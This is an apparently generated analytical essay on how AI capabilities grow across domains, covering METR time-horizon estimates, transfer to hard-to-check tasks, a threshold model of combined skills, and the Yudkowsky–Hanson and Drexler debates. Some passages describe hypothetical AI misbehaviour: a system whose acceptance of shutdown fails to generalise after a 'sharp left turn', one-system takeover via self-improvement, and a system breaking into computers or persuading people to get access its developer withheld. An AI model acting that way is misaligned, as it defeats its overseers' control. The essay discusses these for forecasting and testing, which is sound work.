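Computer use was about two years behind, but time horizons had not clearly stopped growing exponentially in any domain. METR could not tell whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stall, because it had data on few of them. Computer use did not stall. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a later version of OSWorld, one of the tests METR had used. People had completed about 72% of the tasks in the original version.

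METR's estimates were rough. For several benchmarks it had only an overall score for each model, so it had to assume that *β* was 0.6. The method fails altogether in some kinds of work. For example, models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, so there was no meaningful length at which success fell to half.

Growth rates are also hard to compare when one domain has a short horizon and the other a long one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's software results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If the same is true of computer use, its horizon could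 have grown quickly for a while without much improvement in skill.

Within software, the growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by the blogger ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed doubling times by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more. When METR revised its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

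### METR's results in 2026

Progress on software tasks was faster than some specialists expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks.

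METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

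Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". So models are improving at this kind of work too, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to tell whether they are improving as fast as they are at coding. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

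### Success rates on OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without human help, the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

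The type of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. The two types may also differ in length, but the 54-percentage-point gap between them is far larger than the 11-point gap between the two length bands. Neglect probably doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI has plenty of data on its own work and a strong incentive to automate it.

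In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that results on OpenAI's real tasks undermine forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam used general capability scores to extrapolate METR's results to September 2026 and got a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks, which was therefore about 12 minutes. Naam also found that between June and October, the real-task horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one.

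Part of this gap may exist because some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible or need access that the agents don't have. Benchmarks contain few such tasks because their designers try to remove them. If such tasks made up 15% of what people assign, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

The mix of tasks can also change over time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how this complicates measuring how many real software bugs AI fixes. Once AI can fix one kind of bug, people use it for every bug of that kind, leaving only the bugs it can't fix. OpenAI similarly warns about its own figures, because researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. If they now assign harder work, the success rates understate the agents' improvement.

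But messy work was difficult for models even when the set of tasks was fixed. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original experiments succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now well out of date, but the finding suggests that changes in the mix of tasks don't explain the whole gap.

### Whether progress depends on answers a computer can check

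Work outside coding and mathematics may benefit much less from recent AI progress if most of that progress comes from reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

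In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Lee (2026) explains uneven AI performance with an idea from robotics, the *sim-to-real gap*, which is the difference between the simulation used to train a robot and the world in which it has to work. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, collecting years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot could then walk without further changes. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because a hammer shifts in the robot's grip, whereas the floor doesn't react to the robot. A technique that relies on slightly wrong simulated forces may fail with a real hammer.

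Lee argues that programming is like walking, because a programming language has exact rules, so code that works in training will also work outside it. Most office jobs are more like hammering, in Lee's view, because they depend on clients, colleagues and events that nobody can simulate accurately. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028, though many people expect it to.

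This is a good explanation of why some skills are easier to train than others. But that difference limits progress in other professions only if those professions need their own training. A lawyer's work includes reading documents closely and finding gaps in an argument, and a model might learn much of that from tasks a computer can check.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks people who argue as Lee does confuse models being worse at a task with models improving slowly at it. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), he estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, though his evidence varies a lot in quality.

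One of the better examples is LMCA, a collection of over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, made by the nonprofit Redwood Research. It tests how closely a model's scores for the arguments match those given by experts. Todd reports that models have improved steadily for three years and calculates that they will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. The remaining gap is consistent with METR's finding that models still fall short of people at similar work. But judging an argument is probably easier than thinking of a good one.

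Another benchmark measures "research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments. A model designs experiments to improve an AI system, and a model with better taste needs less computing power to achieve the same result. Todd reports that progress on this benchmark accelerated early in 2026. But a computer can measure both the result and the computing power, so this version of research taste is fairly easy to check. Like any task with a reliable score, it therefore provides limited evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

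In Todd's legal example, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in Harvey's legal benchmark in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. The two scores seem to come from different versions of the benchmark, though, so some of the rise may be due to the change in the test.

Some of Todd's other examples measure demand more than skill. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. Todd also says that about a fifth of books are now more than 25% AI-generated and that they bring in about a tenth of revenue, which implies that they earn less than half as much per book as other books. These figures show that people will buy AI-generated writing, but books that cost almost nothing to write can be profitable even if they aren't very good.

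Todd also argues that tasks are checkable to different degrees. Developers can use the same training methods when feedback is slow or imprecise, but progress takes longer. He expects skills learned on checkable tasks to transfer to other work, which is his biggest disagreement with Lee.

Controlled experiments give only limited support for that expectation. Huan and colleagues trained small models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and the models also improved at science, coding and medicine, but the tests in those subjects had answers a computer could check. Such experiments can't show how much training on mathematics helps a model advise an anxious client or choose a research direction. Todd's trends can't show this either, because developers also train models directly on legal and other professional work.

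Todd has the stronger case that models are improving at many tasks that are hard to check, though he acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. His evidence supports the weak claim that most domains improve, but by different amounts. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from transfer.

### Whether each application needs its own data

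In a 2025 discussion with Cotra, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of forecasts of very rapid change, argued that AI systems often have to learn a job by doing it in real organisations. A travel-booking agent, for example, has to encounter unusual cases before it can learn to handle them. This slows progress because collecting the data takes time and few customers want an unreliable system to practise on them.

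Cotra asked whether training on games, code and simulations might eventually transfer well enough to make most of that data unnecessary. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count heavily against his view. They therefore disagreed more about what would happen than about how to interpret the evidence. Cotra pointed out that good tests of transfer are hard to build when outsiders don't know what models have been trained on.

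Some evidence since then favours Cotra's side. Leading models can now learn an unfamiliar board game through practice, and Physical Intelligence's model folded shirts using a robot from which it had no folding data. The model still needed real folding data, but that data could come from a different robot. If office work is similar, developers might need data on negotiation in general, but not from every company that negotiates.

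Narayanan also argued that the consequences of mistakes matter, as well as the supply of data. If a research assistant makes an error in a report, its user can notice and correct it, but a shopping agent that makes an error may spend the user's money. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in one job and unacceptable in another. Cotra asked him about an agent that could reliably do something like planning a wedding, but only slowly and at great expense. Narayanan said he would find that very convincing, because he didn't expect the high costs to last. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable enough.

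How widely people use AI in a domain may not reflect how capable it is there, because some tasks require more reliability than others. If a model's success rate rises from 80% to 95% in every domain, people may start to use it for programming, where they can test the result, but not for booking surgery. The model's effects would then appear to vary much more across domains than its abilities do.

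### Missing tools, missing context and missing skill

A model can have the skills a domain requires and still fail because of its tools. METR notes that OSWorld traced 75% of the failed attempts it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the games in ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software than with the standard software, so the lower score partly reflected the software around the model.

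Missing context can have the same effect. METR writes its tasks so that a new employee or contractor could do them from the instructions alone. In most jobs, people also rely on earlier conversations and on knowing why colleagues did things a certain way. An agent that writes poor code for OpenAI's systems might do much better if it knew what an experienced engineer there knows.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the same model succeeds once it has better tools or the documents a colleague would have, it already had the skill. If it succeeds only after further training on that kind of work, its earlier training had not given it the skill.

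Missing data is hard to distinguish from weak transfer. Training in mathematics can't teach a model what a particular company charges its customers, so lacking that information isn't a failure of transfer. But negotiating a price is a skill, and if a model has to be trained on it separately, its gains in other domains have not spread to negotiation.

The best evidence against the strong claim is that domains improve at different rates. In METR's comparison, the horizon for self-driving doubled about every 20 months, against about every 3 months for competition mathematics, although the two estimates used different methods. The speed-up Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics. In the ADeLe profiles, newer models beat older ones on most abilities but not all. A single cause could still explain these gains if it helps some domains much more than others, but it would not be raising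 them all together.

A domain where AI performance stayed flat while the others improved would be a much clearer refutation of the claim that gains spread across all domains. METR found none, but its benchmarks covered few kinds of work. METR points out that they hardly tested the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

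## How breadth changes what a single advance makes possible

Most things people want an AI system to do, or fear it might do, take several skills. Running an online shop, for example, requires writing product descriptions, keeping accounts and dealing with complaints. A system that is very bad at one of these can't run the shop, however good it is at the others. A system's *reachable actions* are the things it could do with its current skills, tools, access and resources. The number of reachable actions an advance adds depends partly on which skills it improves together.

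### Counting reachable actions

Suppose there are ten skills, and a system is either good enough at each one or isn't. Any three skills together make one action possible, which gives 120 actions:

(10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120

Suppose there are ten skills, and each combination of three makes one action possible, for 120 actions in total. A system with five adequate skills can perform 10 of these actions. It lacks one required skill for 50 others, two for another 50, and all three for the remaining 10.

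| Adequate skills | Reachable actions | Added by the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | – |
| 6 | 20 | 10 |
| 7 | 35 | 15 |
| 8 | 56 | 21 |
| 9 | 84 | 28 |
| 10 | 120 | 36 |

An advance that adds one skill takes the system from 10 possible actions to 20, while one that adds three skills at once takes it from 10 to 56. Three advances that each add one skill also reach 56, passing through 20 and 35, so breadth makes a single step larger without changing the end point.

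A larger step gives people less chance to adjust along the way. Of the 46 actions that the broad advance adds, 16 use at least two of the new skills. Someone who tested three systems, each with only one of the new skills, would have seen none of those 16.

Even advances that add only one skill make more possible over time, because each new skill can combine with all the earlier ones. Steady progress of one skill at a time can therefore look like acceleration to someone who counts what the system can do.

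These numbers do not depend on why an advance is broad. Training a system separately in three skills and releasing the results together produces the same step as improving one ability that underlies all three.

### When gains arrive together

Suppose a model lacks two skills that an action requires, and an advance has a 50% chance of supplying each. If the two gains are independent, the chance that the model can then perform the action is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they always come together, the chance is 0.5. It could also be zero, for example if the developer has the resources to train only one of the two skills.

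The effect reverses when any one of several skills would be enough. Suppose a system could achieve a goal in four ways, each requiring a different skill it lacks, and it has a 0.5 chance of gaining each skill. If the gains are independent, the chance that it gains at least one of the skills is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. If it gains either all four skills or none, the chance is only 0.5.

Many real goals can be reached by several routes, each requiring several skills. The table shows the chance that at least one of four routes opens, assuming no two routes lack the same skill.

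| Skills missing from each route | Independent gains | Gains that come together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 50% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% |
| 3 | 41% | 50% |
| 4 | 23% | 50% |

Correlated gains therefore matter most for goals that are still several skills away. A system that needs only one more skill is more likely to reach its goal if its gains are independent, because it gets several separate chances.

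Correlation also makes extreme results more likely. Suppose the system with five adequate skills has a 50% chance of gaining each of three more. If it gains either all three or none, it stays at 10 actions half the time and reaches 56 the other half, for an average of 33. If the gains are independent, the average is about 29, and the chance of ending at 10 is one in eight, as is the chance of reaching 56.

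### One weak skill can block many actions

Some skills are needed for far more actions than others. Suppose every action requires reliability over long tasks, and that each pair of nine other skills makes one action possible, for 36 in all. A system with seven of the nine skills but no reliability can perform none of these actions. Once it becomes reliable, it can perform 21. A narrow advance can have a large effect if it removes a bottleneck like this.

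Economists use a similar model, in which a product's quality depends on every task that goes into it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to AI. The O-ring model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer.

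In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a product takes ten tasks and a system does each with a quality of 0.8, the overall quality is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Making one task perfect raises it only to 0.13, while raising all ten to 0.9 raises it to 0.35. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a firm may have to automate several tasks at once to benefit, even if the machines improve smoothly. They also criticise forecasts that add up how many of a job's tasks AI can do, because the effect depends on where the bottlenecks are.

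The order of the tasks can matter too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over an unbroken run. If a system can do every step of a five-step job except the third, a person has to take over in the middle. Once it learns the third step, it can do the whole job alone. In this model, steady improvements in AI can therefore produce uneven jumps in productivity.

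Forecasts differ on how long bottlenecks will hold back the economy. Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. Jones expects the largest gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner. In Jones's fastest scenario, economic growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%.

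### Filling gaps with tools, other systems and people

A system doesn't need every skill if it can get help. A language model that is poor at arithmetic can use a calculator, and one that can't operate laboratory equipment can ask a person to do it. In the ten-skill example, two systems with five skills each and none in common can perform only 10 actions each on their own, but all 120 if they work together perfectly.

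Real systems don't work together perfectly. If an action involves two handovers and each succeeds 80% of the time, the handovers alone limit success to 64%. Success also depends on how well a model divides up the work. When different language models used the same library of robot skills, their success varied widely.

A lack of access, money or time can also limit what a system does. Suppose a system has eight adequate skills, one of which is buying supplies, but its developer gives it no way to pay. Of its 56 actions, 21 need that skill, so it can carry out only 35. The restriction works only if the system can't get around it, and a system that can break into computers or persuade people might obtain the money or access that its developer withheld.

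### A common core of problem-solving

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated on Hanson's blog whether AI gains would arrive together. Yudkowsky thought that one AI system might quickly outgrow the rest of the world.

After a later debate, Hanson set out both sides in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about how many powerful insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered. A system built on one such insight might find the next faster than all other researchers combined, rebuild itself to use it, and repeat. It would then learn so well that within weeks it could know more than everyone else put together.

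Yudkowsky also thought a sudden jump was possible without this kind of self-improvement. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees but can do vastly more. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold and is like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea further in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that some system would eventually generalise well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most impressive feats. Humans likewise reached the Moon, although evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. Soares used the term *sharp left turn* for the moment when a system starts to work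 well far outside its training.

Soares expects this because he thinks very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple structure underlies those lessons, just as arithmetic underlies the many facts about what happens when people pool their apples. A system that improves for long enough should therefore end up with the general method.

Soares's main concern was that a system's goals would not generalise as its capabilities would. Nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goals its developers want, so training that made it accept being shut down in familiar situations might fail after the turn. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the replies, also presents the opposing argument that good goals generalise further than capabilities. Its author thinks which view is right depends partly on how closely people supervise the system, and is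 mostly pessimistic.

The threshold model is relevant only to the claim about capabilities. It suggests that a common core is not enough for a sudden jump. Suppose a system lacks five of the ten skills, and every general advance raises all five by one point. If the five skills are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points short of the level required, they become adequate one at a time. If all five are 3 points short, the first two advances make no new actions possible, and the third takes the system from 10 actions to 120. A jump requires either that many skills are about equally far from adequate or that one bottleneck holds back many actions.

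Current AI systems look more like the first case. Their weak spots are scattered, and METR found in 2025 that their abilities at computer use were about two years behind their abilities at software tasks. Developers also release new models every few months, which breaks progress into smaller steps. But removing a bottleneck could still produce the kind of jump that Yudkowsky described. Learning on the job is plausibly such a bottleneck, because almost every long project involves surprises, and models have recently improved at it quickly.

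The comparison with chimpanzees is less convincing than it first appears. Hanson argued that humans pulled ahead through culture, because language let them accumulate and share discoveries. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, so it could produce a threshold without any new general method of thinking. Language models are trained on much of human culture and may already have had most of that benefit. But AI systems can copy and share what they learn far more easily than people can, so they could have a cultural threshold of their own.

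Soares's prediction is also hard to test. Soares wrote that seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might be persuasive, but didn't specify the thresholds. A general-purpose model has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. A believer in the sharp left turn could count this as an early sign of it, while a sceptic could say the model passed one of those thresholds without it. Soares acknowledged that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late.

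### Many separate gains

Hanson expected AI to improve through many small contributions. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him for the research group AI Impacts, describes his interest in *lumpiness*, the extent to which progress comes from a few big improvements rather than many small ones. At the time, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast now looks far too slow, but many small improvements can also add up to fast progress.

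Hanson argued partly from the history of technology, where most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so a single idea that improved all of it would be very unusual. He also pointed to Eurisko, an early AI program whose design Yudkowsky admired. Its creator, Doug Lenat, concluded from it that the main obstacle for AI was a lack of knowledge, because a system that knows more can learn faster.

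In the threshold model, small gains still add up quickly. A system that gains one skill at a time goes from 10 actions to 120 in five steps, and each step adds more actions than the last. Hanson's view therefore implies that a sudden takeover by one system is less likely, but not that AI will remain limited. He expected superintelligent systems eventually, with most of their ability coming from vast knowledge and computing power.

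Language models complicate his view because they do much of their learning in pretraining, before they are applied to a particular task. If tasks share most of what must be learned, as in the earlier illustration of Baxter's formula, progress may look slow while developers work on the shared part and then spread rapidly across tasks, even if pretraining itself improved through thousands of small contributions. The experiments on transfer suggest that how much tasks share varies a great deal.

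*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the two men's predictions about "foom" (explosive self-improvement) and puts Hanson slightly ahead. One reader of the essay credited Hanson with seeing how much AI would depend on human knowledge, and Yudkowsky with expecting developers to retrain systems instead of combining parts of old ones. The reader also said that the most useful systems mostly didn't produce new knowledge, but that is no longer true.

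Separate gains could also turn into broad ones if each new skill helps a system acquire the next. *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* argues that such a system poses different safety problems from one that only has many skills. Suppose a system lacks five skills and gains one of them, and each new skill has a 90% chance of leading to the next. The system then has a 66% chance of gaining all five. If the chance at each step is 50%, that falls to 6%. The likelihood that a narrow advance leads to broad gains can therefore depend heavily on how much each skill helps with the next.

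AI research is an obvious example of a skill that could lead to others, since a system that is good at it could help train its successors in anything. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would still not be sufficient for superintelligence. One possible obstacle is that even an excellent automated researcher needs some way to tell whether its successor has become a better negotiator or manager. Improvement might stop in domains where this feedback is slow or unreliable.

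### Broad services from narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether broad ability had to come from a single broad system. He proposed *comprehensive AI services*, in which many relatively narrow systems each perform tasks such as translation or planning. Together they could do everything people expect of a general intelligence, including developing new services.

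Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each AI service is a tile that covers part of the space, and broader services are larger tiles. Many small tiles can cover as much of the space as a few large ones, so a set of services can be broad even if each service is narrow.

A system made of many AI services has to send each task to a suitable one. Drexler suggested describing both tasks and services by lists of numbers, arranged so that a task's numbers are close to those of the services that can do it. Existing programs could search more than ten million such lists in milliseconds. If no existing service could do a task, a slower and more expensive service would build one that could. A missing skill would then delay the task and make it more expensive, but not impossible.

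This fits the version of the threshold model in which separate systems work together. Ten systems with one skill each can perform none of the 120 actions alone but all of them together. A company that tested each system separately would badly underestimate what they could do together.

The main criticism of Drexler's proposal was that unified systems would work better. In Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah as saying that systems trained as a whole tend to outperform systems that people assemble from parts. Another critic argued that merging services would be more efficient if many of them need similar abilities.

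Hanson was more sympathetic to Drexler and compared the question to why companies do some work themselves and buy the rest from others. Keeping work together makes sense when it needs close coordination, but otherwise smaller suppliers are usually more efficient. Hanson thought the critics were too quick to assume that AI would be an exception.

Drexler's critics were right about the individual models. He had found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge, but language models now work in mathematics, law and robotics. Drexler was right, though, that models would be only one component of larger systems. GPT-6 Astra did far better at the games in ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning, and Harvey surrounds general models with legal tools. In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that systems with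 many components have become dominant, as his earlier proposal anticipated.

Drexler also thinks that AI will often find ways around bottlenecks, by dividing jobs differently or replacing a whole process instead of automating its parts. In the threshold model, several sets of skills could then achieve the same result, so one weak skill would block only some of the routes. A warehouse robot that can't grip soft packages could still be useful if the company switched to rigid boxes. This is a good reply where such alternatives exist, but it doesn't help when every route depends on the same step, such as a clinical trial that takes years.

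### From finding software flaws to using them

The threshold model is one way to explain the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's security skills. Its predecessor could find flaws but rarely exploit them, so building exploits was a bottleneck. Once that skill improved, other skills that earlier models already had, such as reading large programs and finding their mistakes, became useful.

A narrow gain would have been enough to produce this effect, so the effect isn't evidence that gains spread across domains. But building exploits draws on coding, planning and persistence, and Anthropic credits improvements in several such abilities. The same advance can count as one skill or several, depending on how finely skills are divided. The numbers in the threshold model are therefore only illustrations, not estimates of how many actions a real system has gained.

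Security also shows how bottlenecks can work against defenders. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can break a chain. If a company has 20 serious flaws and a 95% chance of fixing each one, it has only a 36% chance of fixing them all, and an attacker may need only one. But the attacker still has to get through the other stages of the attack, and the company can use the same AI to find its flaws first.

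### What testers should measure

Testers usually give a model separate scores in coding, biology, persuasion and so on. To judge what the model could do, they also need to know which skills an action requires and which of those the model still lacks. They could start with the most harmful actions and work backwards to the skills they require. In the ten-skill example, when a system has five adequate skills, 50 further actions each require only one skill that the system lacks, so a missing skill that many of these actions require deserves particular attention.

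Testers can't try every combination of skills, because 10 skills make 120 sets of three and 30 skills make 4,060. But they can test the most important combinations as complete tasks and compare the results with the scores for each skill. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of three independent stages, it should complete the whole task about 73% of the time. A result of 40% would suggest that it has trouble moving from one stage to the next, perhaps because it loses track of earlier work. Better software could suddenly remove that difficulty.

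Testers should repeat important tests with the tools, other models and human help that a real user might have. Changing one of these at a time would show which gaps are easy to fill. A model that fails alone but succeeds with an hour of help from a graduate student is much closer to being dangerous than its score suggests.

Comparing successive models would help too. If two skills have repeatedly improved together, forecasters should consider it more likely that the next model will improve at both. Since pass rates can hide steady improvement, testers should also record how far each model gets through a task, as the AI Security Institute did with its simulated attack.
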